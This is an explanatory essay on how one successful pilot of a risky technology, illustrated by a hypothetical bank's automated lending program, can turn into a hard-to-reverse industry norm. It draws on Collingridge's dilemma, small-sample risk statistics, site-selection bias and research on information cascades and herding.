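# How one successful pilot of a risky technology becomes an industry norm that is hard to reverse

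## What does it mean for a pilot to become a norm that cannot be reversed?

Organisations often try a risky technology on a small scale before deciding whether to use it everywhere. Many of these trials end without wider adoption, but after others, competitors copy the first user and regulators come to expect the technology. Within a few years, an organisation that wants to do without it has to explain why.

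Suppose a bank long known for caution lets a computer program decide small-business loans in one region for six months. The program works faster than the loan officers, and no more borrowers than usual fall behind on payments. The bank declares the trial a success. Its rivals assume that such a careful bank must have checked the program, and they buy similar ones, mostly from the same supplier. The banking supervisor publishes guidance that describes automated lending as sound practice, and the banks let their loan officers go. In the fifth year, the first recession since the trial reveals that the programs all misjudge the same kind of borrower. By then, hardly anyone is left who can assess the loans by hand. Nobody acted recklessly, but a six-month trial during economic growth could not have revealed the fault.

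### Pilots and norms

A pilot is a limited use of a technology that its host presents as a trial, before any decision to adopt it generally. This definition includes pilots that test very little. In *Trying It Out*, a review of British government pilots for the Cabinet Office, Jowell (2003) wanted to reserve the term for rigorous early evaluation of a policy that was still open to adjustment. Many of the pilots in the review fell short of that. According to PIRU, a British policy research unit, some were never evaluated, and in others the decision came before the evaluators had reported.

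A pilot is sensitive if failure could do serious harm, or if the organisation hosting it is known for caution, so that success persuades others. The bank's trial met both conditions. A norm is a practice that an industry expects its members to follow, whether or not the law requires it, so a member that doesn't follow it must explain why. Entrenchment is the process by which a practice becomes steadily harder to stop. Reversibility is how easily and quickly an organisation can stop. It is a matter of degree, so "cannot be reversed" means very hard to reverse, and anyone who uses the phrase has to show that the practice has reached that point.

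### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known statement of the problem comes from David Collingridge, a British historian of science, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the two conditions he started from. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must still be able to change it. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

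Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time these harms were clear, cars were hard to change because so many other things depended on them and would have to change too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, puts more weight on the constituencies that form around a technology, gain an interest in keeping it, and obstruct efforts to control it.

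Writers on AI policy have adopted Collingridge's dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. But the dilemma was only the first half of Collingridge's argument, and Genus and Stirling find in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people cite it far more often than they engage with the rest. Collingridge never claimed that the dilemma could not be overcome, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also notes.

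He proposed choosing technologies that stay correctable, or "corrigible", instead of trying to forecast the effects of a truly new one. A decision is corrigible when a mistake would be found quickly and cheaply, would do little damage in the meantime, and would cost little to correct. Genus and Stirling take this to mean keeping several technical options alive and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, it means picking the option with low fixed costs, since that one loses least if the choice proves wrong. Competition discourages all this, because rivals racing to perfect one technology stop exploring the alternatives. The invented banks could have kept loan officers at work in a fifth of their branches and bought from two suppliers, but each would have taken on an expense that its competitors avoided.

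Collingridge conceded that flexibility is generally expensive. Croy argues that how much of it is worth paying for depends on how bad the mistakes will be and how often they will occur, which is the kind of forecast Collingridge thought nobody could make. In 1908, for example, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring the air for car exhaust. Croy adds that a less flexible path can be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* also raises the risk of acting too late. Croy's modest amendment seems right: some of the alternatives under development should always be correctable, though not necessarily all.

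The record since 1980 is better than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control usually lagged and then caught up. Industrial countries, for example, put millions of polluting cars on the road before they reduced their emissions. Catching up was easiest where the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. It was hard where the kind of harm was previously unknown, such as the damage chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer. The article treats an unfamiliar kind of harm as a better predictor of trouble than a new technology. By the article's standard, late control is a success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. The invented banks would not meet this condition, because their losses all arrive in the same recession.

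### Six steps, and how to check each one

Collingridge wrote about technologies in general, but the bank's story is narrower and has six steps: trial, declared success, imitation, official endorsement, dependence, and late evidence of harm. Credit derivatives, police facial recognition, cloud computing and, since April 2026, AI models that find and exploit software flaws are candidates for the same sequence. This sequence is easy to fit to almost anything in hindsight, so each step needs an observation that would count against it.

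| Step | What would show that it happened | What would show that it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trial | The use has limits, and a review comes before any general adoption | The host had already decided to adopt, or never limited the use |
| Declared success | The host or the supplier publicly calls the trial a success | The host reports mixed results, or quietly stops |
| Imitation | Later adopters point to the first one and do little testing themselves | Later adopters run their own tests, and some of them decline |
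| Official endorsement | A regulator's guidance, approval or rule makes adoption look safer or more expected | Regulators stay silent or warn, and adoption grows anyway |
| Dependence | Adopters dismiss the staff and close the systems that the old method needs | The old method still runs, and adopters can return to it at short notice |
| Late evidence of harm | A harm that the trial could not have revealed appears after most of the industry has adopted | The harm shows up early, or years of use in bad conditions reveal none |

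"Success" is the hardest of these terms to define. *Judging success in policy pilots* (2022), from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, describes a framework by Marsh and McConnell that separates success in making policy, such as building a stable coalition and meeting little opposition, from success of the programme itself. A trial can win everyone's support and still provide no evidence about the harm that matters. Jowell's review went further and held that a pilot which exposes a flawed policy should be "viewed as a success rather than a failure", a phrase that the Centre for Public Impact's *U-turns* quotes with approval. If every pilot in an industry ends in a favourable announcement, that is a reason to examine the pilots more closely.

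Imitation is difficult to establish from adoption dates alone. Two banks that adopt in the same year may have copied a third, or each may have run a good test and reached the same answer. The best evidence is what later adopters wrote when they made their decision. The order of the steps can also vary. If the supervisor issued guidance before any rival adopted the technology, competition probably contributed less to its spread.

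The last step may never come. The evidence gap is the time between wide adoption and having enough evidence to judge the risk, and that evidence may be reassuring. In that case, the industry will have copied its neighbours, relied on an official's word and dismantled its alternatives without bad consequences. Whether it was lucky or well informed depends on what it knew at the time.

### Four senses of "irreversible"

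To say that a norm cannot be reversed can mean several things. In arms control, according to *Approaching irreversibility in global nuclear politics*, different actors have used "irreversibility" in sometimes conflicting ways. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that in one sense the idea is unhelpful because time runs one way, which makes even an afternoon of tennis irreversible. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, offers a more usable test with two parts. A technology is reversible if people can stop its further development and deployment, and if they can undo its bad results. A technology can pass the first part and fail the second, as when a bank switches off its lending program in an afternoon but still owns the bad loans.

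When somebody claims that an industry cannot stop, the claim may have any of four meanings.

Reversal is *technically impossible* when no amount of effort or money could restore what was there before. The usual example is an extinct species. Reversing an industry practice is rarely impossible in this sense, because people could in principle rebuild the old way of working.

Reversal is *too costly* when it is possible but the adopter can't or won't pay for it. Most claims about entrenched technology are probably of this kind, and they are incomplete unless they specify who would pay and how quickly. For example, a large bank could rehire loan officers over three years, while a small lender that tried would go under. The same adopter may also find the cost absurd in a calm year but acceptable after a disaster.

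A statute, a long contract or a coalition of beneficiaries can block reversal legally or politically, even when there is money to pay for it. Such a block can last for decades, but unlike a cost, it can disappear with one vote.

People may still know how a technology works after an industry gives it up. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, but MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that some of this knowledge can be lost. Part of what weapons designers know is tacit, meaning that equations and diagrams do not capture it. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would become "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense, and making them again would partly resemble inventing them again. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, reaches a similar position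 from the study of large technical systems. A weapons complex needs money, recruits and political will, and it starts to decay without them. But Ritchie grants that no process can guarantee permanent disarmament, since a state determined to rearm whatever the time and cost would probably succeed.

The argument about tacit knowledge implies that the method a pilot replaces can be easier to lose than the new one. A method that can be stored in a file, such as a computer program, survives its authors' retirement because anyone with a copy can run it. The loan officers' judgement, however, depended on the people who had it. Once the banks have let them go, the old method begins to be uninvented, and returning to it becomes harder every year even if the new technology never improves.

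### Spreading because it is good

A technology can pass through the first five steps simply because it works. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that people mostly adopt innovations for their benefits, willingly and often with enthusiasm. But the article also notes that these benefits tend to be immediate and concrete and to go to the adopter, while the harms tend to come late and fall on many people at once. A bank's satisfaction with its lending program is therefore good evidence about the bank's costs but weak evidence about what happens to the whole banking system in a recession.

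Large losses from going back are also weak evidence that a technology is entrenched. Giving up anaesthetics would be disastrous for hospitals, almost entirely because patients would be so much worse off. An adopter that goes back loses the advantages of the new method, but it also has to break contracts, hire new staff and work through months of disruption. The technology is entrenched if the losses from the switch itself are large. A good technology can also be entrenched, and this isn't a problem until the evidence about it changes.

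The best way to tell whether a practice persists because it is useful or because it is hard to abandon is to watch what adopters do when credible evidence of harm arrives. If those who can easily abandon it do so and the others keep it, the difficulty of abandoning it is sustaining the practice. If both groups examine the evidence and keep the technology, they probably still think it is worth having. Before such evidence exists, newcomers are the next best guide, since a bank founded last year has no old investments to protect. If it tests a lending program against human loan officers and chooses the program, that suggests the program is worth having. But a newcomer answers to the same supervisor as everyone else and may adopt the program because the supervisor expects it to, so a new bank in a country whose supervisor has taken no position is a better comparison.

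## How much does one successful pilot show about the risks?

A trial without accidents rules out high accident rates but not low ones. The lowest rate it can rule out depends mostly on how many opportunities there were for an accident.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every use of a technology has the same unknown probability p of causing a serious failure, and that one use has no bearing on the next. The chance that n uses in a row all go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, such a clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against large values of p. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the value of p that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

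(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works well when n is above 30.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, published when keyhole surgery was booming and some surgeons claimed to have had no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without accidentally cutting a bile duct can rule out an injury rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

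If fifty organisations use a new system for eight weeks and report no incident, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/400, or 0.75%, on the risk per organisation per week. Over a year, each organisation's chance of at least one incident could be as high as 1 − 0.9925⁵², or about 32%. A pilot with no incidents is therefore compatible with about sixteen of the fifty organisations having one within a year. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would require 300 organisation-years without an incident, which would take these fifty organisations six years.

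The 32% is an upper bound on the risk rather than a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommends combining the data with what is already known about the risk. Where little is known, the estimate depends on the starting assumption. For 400 clean organisation-weeks, two common neutral assumptions give average estimates of about 0.25% and 0.12% a week. In drug safety, regulatory guidance tells companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make some of them look more common than they are. Somebody who knows that similar systems rarely fail may reasonably put the risk far below 32%, but the evidence for that comes mostly from the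 earlier systems and hardly at all from the pilot.

### When fifty organisations count as one

The calculation treats the 400 organisation-weeks as independent. If all fifty organisations run the same software from the same supplier, one fault can hit all of them in the same week, and a week without faults produces fifty clean reports about one product. In the extreme case, where every fault hits every user, the pilot has only eight independent observations, one per week. The rule of three is too rough for so few observations, but the original equation, (1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, gives an upper bound of about 31% a week, which is too high to rule out much.

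The pilot is still weak evidence if each fault affects only one user in ten. At least one of the fifty users would almost certainly notice a fault, so eight weeks without a report again mean that faults could occur in up to about 31% of weeks. Each organisation's risk could then be as high as a tenth of that, about 3% a week, or roughly 80% over a year. Counting all 400 user-weeks separately is fair only for failures with local causes, such as an employee entering the wrong settings.

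*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the formal theory of this problem. They showed that a scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off when everyone uses it, because the errors then coincide. Users of one product vary in how much they have in common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), which draws on data-science contests, found that developers using AI converged on the same defaults wherever they left a choice to the model, while the choices they made themselves stayed diverse. Fifty organisations with the same supplier therefore probably provide between one and fifty independent observations a week.

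Successive weeks of a pilot also resemble one another. The economy grew throughout the hypothetical bank's trial, so its loans, however many there were, amounted to a single observation of the risk that mattered.

### Chosen sites

A pilot's failure rate also depends on where the pilot took place, and the hosts seldom resemble the rest of their industry. The clearest measurement of this comes from a harmless technology, the reports that the American company Opower sends households to compare their energy use with their neighbours'. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) examined 111 randomised trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households, and used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101. The predictions were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high, while the press had credited the programme with savings of around 2%.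 Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas had joined early, and their customers responded more. Many utilities had also started with their heaviest users, who cut their consumption most.

Ten trials with half a million households did not remove this error, because the early sites all differed from the wider population in the same direction. Each trial's results were valid for its own site. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) explains that the bias lies in the gap between the trial population and everyone else, so nobody can detect it from the trial's own results.

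In the 1990s, two large trials tested carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a narrowed artery in the neck. Only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates could take part. The results were good, and use of the operation nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues (*JAMA*, 1998) then examined 113,300 patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Patients at hospitals that had taken part in the trials had a 43% lower risk of death than patients at hospitals that rarely did the operation. But even the trial hospitals had a substantially higher death rate in everyday practice than the trials had reported. The selection of hospitals therefore explains only part of the gap between the trTrials' results and everyday practice, and the selection of patients and surgeons within those hospitals probably explains some of the rest.

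Results in ordinary practice are not always worse than in trials. In *Procedural Risks of Carotid Intervention in 19,000 Patients*, deaths after the same operation were broadly in line with the trials, perhaps because surgeons had gained experience and selected patients better. Results were worse for stenting, a newer treatment that holds the artery open with a small tube. Ten of the 307 stented patients who already had symptoms died, and this 3.3% death rate was higher than in any of the five trials used for comparison. *Effectiveness of Transcarotid vs Transfemoral Carotid Stenting for Stroke Prevention* also reports more strokes and deaths than many stenting trials. It describes trial results as often the best case, because operators had to pass a rigorous evaluation before they could enrol anyone. If results in practice catch up with the trials as a technique matures, a pilot is most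 misleading in the early years, when other organisations are deciding whether to copy it.

Site selection can also make a technology look worse than it is. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) cites a federal reading programme that had a significantly smaller effect in hand-picked school districts than in all the districts it funded.

### Why results shrink at scale

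Researchers who study social programmes call the loss of effect after a trial a "voltage drop". ANU's *Making evidence scalable from the start can prevent policy 'voltage drops'* reports that between 50 and 90% of programmes suffer one. In *The Science of Using Science*, Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019) model why a programme's net effect on a person, defined as its benefit minus its cost, could differ between a trial and a whole population. Apart from unrepresentative participants and statistical error, the main reason is that quality is hard to maintain. Graduate students often run academic trials for little or no extra pay, and they are able, obedient and committed to the project. A government that wants thousands of such people has to pay much more or accept lower quality.

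After a trial in Tennessee found that smaller classes helped pupils, California reduced class sizes statewide and had to hire many inexperienced teachers without full certification. The gains were much smaller than in Tennessee. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues stress that scale can also help, since telephones become more useful as more people own them and bulk buying lowers costs. Their model does not predict which effect will be larger.

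Part of the apparent shrinkage comes from selective publication rather than scale. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared "nudges", which are small changes in how a choice is presented, in academic journals and in 126 trials run mostly by two American government units. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, because studies that found small effects often went unpublished. An industry that learns about pilots from press releases has the same problem, because a bank that tries lending software and gives it up seldom announces it.

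Nearly all of this research measures lost benefits, and a reading programme that stops working wastes money but injures no one. The research is still relevant to risk because the skilled staff who make a pilot succeed are often the people who would catch its mistakes. When ordinary staff take over, errors that the pilot team would have corrected immediately may reach customers.

### Harms that the trial could not record

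Most pilots measure what their hosts hope to gain. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking any claim that a treatment caused no serious harm by asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. General quality-of-life scores can't replace that search. The invented bank recorded whether borrowers repaid, but not the sound businesses that the program turned away. People outside a trial rarely appear in its data, whether they are refused applicants or passers-by in a police trial of live facial recognition. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues give the example of an experiment that hands large sums of money to some people in a village and thereby changes the village economy for everyone. They warn of such effects but leave them out of their model.

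Other harms are too rare to show up in a small trial. A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses has a 96% chance of not occurring in 400 uses, but a million uses would produce about a hundred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Developers test AI models on hundreds or thousands of requests before the public sends billions. The researchers estimated how likely each test request was to produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did, and extrapolated from the riskiest requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Near misses can therefore provide evidence about risk even when a trial records no failures. But the method assumes that later requests resemble the test requests, and that people who want to misuse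 the model do not change their approach after a failed attempt.

Attackers do change their approach, which breaks the rule of three's assumption that the probability of failure stays constant. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 releases of popular software. Ordinary bugs are found fastest just after a release, but in 431 of these releases, the first security flaw took longer to emerge after the release than the second took after the first. The researchers call this initial quiet period a honeymoon, and its median length was 110 days. They attribute it mainly to attackers needing time to learn a new system, and releases that reused old code had shorter honeymoons. An eight-week pilot lasts about half as long as the median honeymoon. The flaws in the study date from 1999 to 2008, and attackers with AI can probably learn a system much faster now,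 but they still have little reason to study a new product with few users.

### Pilots that come after the decision

A pilot can have aims other than learning whether something works. For *The Multiple Purposes of Policy Piloting and Their Consequences* (2015), Ettelt, Mays and Allen interviewed 31 officials, evaluators and local managers about three English health and social care programmes of the mid-2000s. They found that testing whether the policy worked was only one of four aims. The others were to start implementing the policy, show other areas how to do it, and work out the practical details. These aims overlapped and shifted during the pilots.

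In one programme, thirteen local authorities gave people who needed social care a budget to spend on services of their choice, and compared them with a randomised control group. Less than a year in, a new minister announced that the budgets would soon be national policy. Local staff then had to explain to the control group why they were still withholding the budgets. Another programme tested remote monitoring of patients at home in a trial with over 6,000 participants. During the trial, the health department paid for a network that encouraged the rest of the health service to invest in the same equipment. Interviewees told Ettelt and colleagues that a main reason for such an ambitious trial was to convince sceptics.

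Ettelt and Mays (2014) report in *Policy piloting as policy learning* that commitment to the policy came before the pilots in all three programmes, and that there was little sign of anyone learning from the findings. In *Policy experiments*, Ettelt connects the limited influence of such trials with the psychologist Donald Campbell's 1969 observation that governments struggle to experiment in the scientific sense. Campbell thought this was because a government that has promised a measure will work finds it hard to accept evidence that it doesn't. Three programmes from one department are a small sample, but they were among the most rigorously evaluated pilots in England, so governments are unlikely to learn more from less careful ones.

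A pilot's aim affects how much a clean result shows about risk. A host that wants to demonstrate a method picks the most capable sites, "like the expert chef doing a cooking demonstration", as Ettelt and colleagues put it. *Success in policy piloting* (Checkland, 2021) describes the English health service's Vanguard pilots of integrated care as well funded and supported. Later adopters could not count on the same advantages. Such sites are useful for learning a technique, but their results are a poor guide to how often it will go wrong elsewhere. An outsider can often tell whether a pilot is a demonstration or a test by asking whether the host wrote down in advance which result would make it stop.

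### What a pilot can settle

A pilot is excellent evidence about common failures. If a system had a one-in-twenty chance of causing an incident at each organisation each week, and incidents were independent, the chance of 400 organisation-weeks without an incident would be about one in a billion. A pilot also shows whether the system works with existing equipment, what it costs to run, and whether staff will use it.

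Even an unrepresentative pilot can be the right choice. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) models a small trial that decides whether a treatment goes on to a larger one, which then decides adoption. With a very small budget, it is best to study a single uniform group, because spreading a few participants over many groups makes an effect hard to distinguish from noise. If the second trial is large and representative, the first can favour the group that seems most likely to benefit, since the second will stop a treatment that harms the wider population. That justification for favouring one group fails when an industry goes straight from the pilot to general use.

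The second trial needs ordinary sites if its results are to apply to the wider industry. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* describes sorting sites by type, drawing at random within each type, and replacing a site that declines with another of the same type. The trial also needs ordinary conditions. *Will It Scale* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2024) describes a smart thermostat that was expected to save a lot of energy but didn't in general use, because most customers undid the power-saving settings. The engineers could have found this out by testing the settings customers chose.

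Bad conditions need a separate test. The hypothetical bank could have run its program on loan applications from the last recession, and a software buyer can hire specialists to attack a new system before criminals do. If the participants use several suppliers, a week without problems is stronger evidence about the technology in general but weaker evidence about any one product. Somebody also has to track what happens to people outside the trial, including the applicants the program refused.

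Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also recommend that governments repeat a trial until the probability that its finding is true reaches at least 95%, and then keep measuring with an experiment at full scale. Measuring at full scale matters most for rare harms, because more organisations accumulate experience faster. Fifty organisations need six years to accumulate 300 organisation-years, while 500 need about seven months. But most of that evidence arrives after 500 organisations have adopted the system, and if they all bought it from one supplier, seven months without an incident provide only about thirty weekly observations of any fault they share.

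## Why do rivals copy a pilot before the evidence is in?

A rival that wants to know whether the first adopter's technology is safe can run its own trial, wait years for data, or look at what other organisations have decided. Looking at others is free and immediate. Economists and sociologists have several explanations for why organisations rely on it even when it misleads them.

### Information cascades

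*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that people who all reason correctly can still end up copying a mistake. In the paper's model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, and nobody gains from conformity itself. Each person has some private, imperfect evidence about its value and sees what earlier people decided, but not their evidence.

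Suppose several banks are considering a lending program that, before any assessment, is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose also that each bank's own assessment is right 70% of the time and that the program is in fact bad.

The first bank has only its own assessment, so there is a 30% chance that it adopts because that assessment is wrongly favourable. The second bank can infer the first bank's assessment from its decision. If its own assessment agrees, it makes the same choice. If the two assessments conflict, they cancel out and it may as well toss a coin. The second bank therefore adopts with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 if the first adopted, and declines with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if the first declined.

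| First two decisions | Chance, if the program is bad | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both adopt | 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5% | Every later bank adopts |
| Both decline | 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5% | Every later bank declines |
| One adopts, one declines | 21% | The third bank starts afresh |

If the first two banks adopted, the third adopts even when its own assessment is unfavourable. That assessment cancels the first bank's favourable one, but the second bank's decision is still some evidence that the program is good, because a bank with a favourable assessment was more likely to adopt. By Bayes' rule, the third bank should put the chance that the program is good at 57%. The fourth bank learns nothing from the third, which would have adopted either way, so it faces the same choice and adopts too. The same is true of every later bank, so a hundred adoptions provide no more evidence than the first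 two. This process is called an information cascade.

When the first two banks disagree, the process starts again with the next pair, so the chance that the industry eventually settles on the bad program is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7%. A cascade of either kind starts within the first four decisions about 96% of the time.

A bank that ignored the others would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching them helps a little. But if 25 banks showed each other their assessments and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Together the banks have the evidence they need, but each sees only whether the others adopted the technology, not the assessments behind those decisions. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call this an externality. A bank that acted on its own doubts would inform every bank after it, but it alone would bear the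 risk of being wrong.

Rivals therefore have little reason to wait to see what other rivals do. Waiting helps only if it brings independent evidence, which can take years to appear for a rare harm. The 70% accuracy figure is also optimistic for such harms, since a short trial barely tests for them. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that if each assessment is right 55% of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade is 43.4%, compared with a 45% chance of error for a bank that decides alone.

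If there is a cascade, the records of later adopters should show doubts that they set aside because of what others had done. Where such records are missing, unexplained local differences are weaker evidence of one. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest tonsillectomy as an example. Doctors removed the tonsils of millions of children without controlled studies to support the operation, and in the late 1960s and 1970s it was six times as common in New England as in Sweden.

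### Why a cautious first adopter counts for more

Rivals learn more about a technology when a cautious organisation adopts it than when an enthusiastic one does. Suppose an enthusiastic bank adopts 90% of good technologies and 60% of bad ones, while a cautious bank adopts 50% of good ones and 10% of bad ones. If a technology is equally likely to be good or bad, adoption by the enthusiastic bank raises the chance that it is good to 60%, while adoption by the cautious bank raises it to 83%. The CIA has unusually strong reasons to protect its data, so when it signed a contract for commercial cloud computing, other buyers could infer more from its decision than from an enthusiastic buyer's.

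The cautious bank earned its reputation on technologies whose faults its tests could find. If the new technology has a fault that no six-month trial could reveal, the bank is as likely to adopt it as it would be to adopt a sound one, so its decision is no evidence about that fault. Rivals that assume the bank's care covers every kind of risk will overestimate what it knows.

An industry can make worse decisions when the first firm to decide is slightly more accurate than its rivals. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that the second firm then defers to the first, and so does everyone else. If the leader is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, the whole industry copies the leader and is wrong 29% of the time. If the leader is right only 69% of the time, the second firm acts on its own assessment, which gives later firms more to learn from, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to about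 20%. Copying is still worthwhile when the leader is much more accurate, such as one that is right 95% of the time.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also explain why the best-informed organisation may go first. Every organisation would like to wait and learn from the others, but if delay hurts them, the one with the best evidence has the least to gain by waiting. The researchers note that society might do better if those with the least accurate evidence decided first, but find it hard to see how that order would arise by itself.

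A respected adopter may also raise the value of adoption for others. Terlaak (2007) contrasts the view that certain adopters reveal better information with the view that they add social or economic value to the practice. For example, a supplier with a famous customer may attract investment and skilled staff, which benefit later buyers whether or not the famous customer tested the technology.

### Failing in company

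Managers usually make the decisions about technology. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers may copy others and ignore their own information because the labour market judges them by their decisions. In their model, skilled managers tend to see the same evidence, while unskilled managers see only noise. Two managers who make the same mistake may therefore both be skilled but have seen the same misleading evidence, whereas a manager who makes a mistake alone looks unskilled. The second manager copies the first to avoid that risk, and the first welcomes being copied for the same reason.

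Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that this kind of herding doesn't require skilled managers to see related evidence. In most cases, it is enough that a manager wants to look right. Suppose a manager has weighed the first bank's adoption against her own doubts and thinks a program has a 60% chance of gaining £1 million and a 40% chance of losing £2 million. On average, her bank would lose £200,000 by adopting it. But if the market judges her only on whether she predicted the outcome correctly, she should adopt it, because success is more likely than failure. This incentive is even stronger for a technology that nearly always works but very occasionally causes a disaster.

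In *Reason based Choice Among Group and Individual Investors in the Stock Market*, Barber, Heath and Odean describe how managers often bought expensive IBM computers when cheaper ones were probably as good, because "No one ever got fired for buying IBM".

To separate this motive from a cascade, researchers have to vary the manager's exposure to blame while keeping the evidence about the technology the same. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* comes close to this by comparing stock analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability. Its model predicts that a high reputation makes people less likely to follow the herd, both because they trust their own evidence more and because a bad outcome hurts them less, and the results were broadly consistent with this. However, herding is easier to detect in analysts, who make frequent public forecasts, than in an executive who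 buys one large system in ten years.

### Looking like a proper organisation

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell give three reasons why organisations in the same field become so alike: political pressure, shared professional standards, and imitation as a standard response to uncertainty (quoted in the online post *We ask...why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices*). They call the last of these mimetic isomorphism. An organisation that can't tell which method works can still adopt one that outsiders regard as proper.

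Copying for legitimacy doesn't depend on the technology working. A bank might install lending software because investors expect a modern bank to have it, but still let its loan officers make the decisions. An organisation with this motive can announce the purchase and never measure the result, whereas one that copies to learn should want to know how the first adopter's loans performed. Low use after a well-publicised adoption is therefore a sign of copying for legitimacy, though it can also mean that the technology disappointed its users.

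### When the number of adopters is itself a reason

Abrahamson and Rosenkopf (1993), in *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons*, describe a pressure to adopt that comes from the sheer number of organisations that have already adopted. The pressure is institutional when an organisation fears looking different from them, and competitive when it fears that its rivals will profit from adopting and leave it with below-average results.

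The pressure to adopt can grow with each adoption, as in a hypothetical case of ten banks considering a lending program. The first bank expects to gain £1 million from the program, the second expects to lose £1 million, the third £2 million, and so on up to the tenth, which expects to lose £9 million. Each adoption costs every bank that abstains £1.1 million in lost customers and difficult conversations with investors. Once the first bank adopts, abstaining would cost the second £1.1 million, so it adopts and loses £1 million instead. Abstaining would then cost the third bank £2.2 million, more than the £2 million it expects to lose by adopting, so it adopts too. The same comparison leads the rest to adopt, though nine of the ten banks would have been better off if none had.

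Each bank in the example has a threshold, the number of adopters at which it gives in and adopts too. If the second bank had expected to lose £2 million, its threshold would have been two adopters, and the bandwagon would have stopped at the first bank. A small difference in one bank's expected loss determines whether one bank adopts or ten do, so the final number of adopters is a poor guide to how much the industry likes the technology.

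No bank in the example changes its opinion of the program. In an information cascade, the tenth adoption adds no information, but here it adds as much pressure as the second did. A monopolist could also copy a pilot because it learned from firms elsewhere, but not because it feared a rival. Real organisations can have several motives at once, and the banks that sought access in 2026 to Mythos, Anthropic's cyber-capable model, may have had more than one.

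### Experiments on firms

Adoption figures alone rarely show which of these mechanisms caused the adoption. Bikhchandani and Sharma think it may even be impossible to use market data to distinguish deliberate copying from "spurious herding", their term for similar organisations making the same choice independently. An experiment can at least show whether news about rivals changes a firm's plans.

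*Innovation without borders* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in late 2025 with 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. Each firm guessed what share of firms of its own size and sector had invested in AI, both at home and in Germany, France and Italy. A random half then received the true figures. The average guess for the home country was 14 percentage points too low. Informed firms planned to put 10.13% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.33% for the others. The informed firms had learned what share of similar firms had invested, but not whether those investments had paid off or done any harm.

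When firms expected one percentage point more of their domestic competitors to invest in AI, they raised AI's share of their own investment by 0.57 points. News about foreign firms had no significant effect. The response was also stronger in less concentrated markets, which suggests that firms feared falling behind. But learning could explain some of the difference between domestic and foreign news, because domestic competitors work under conditions more like the firm's own.

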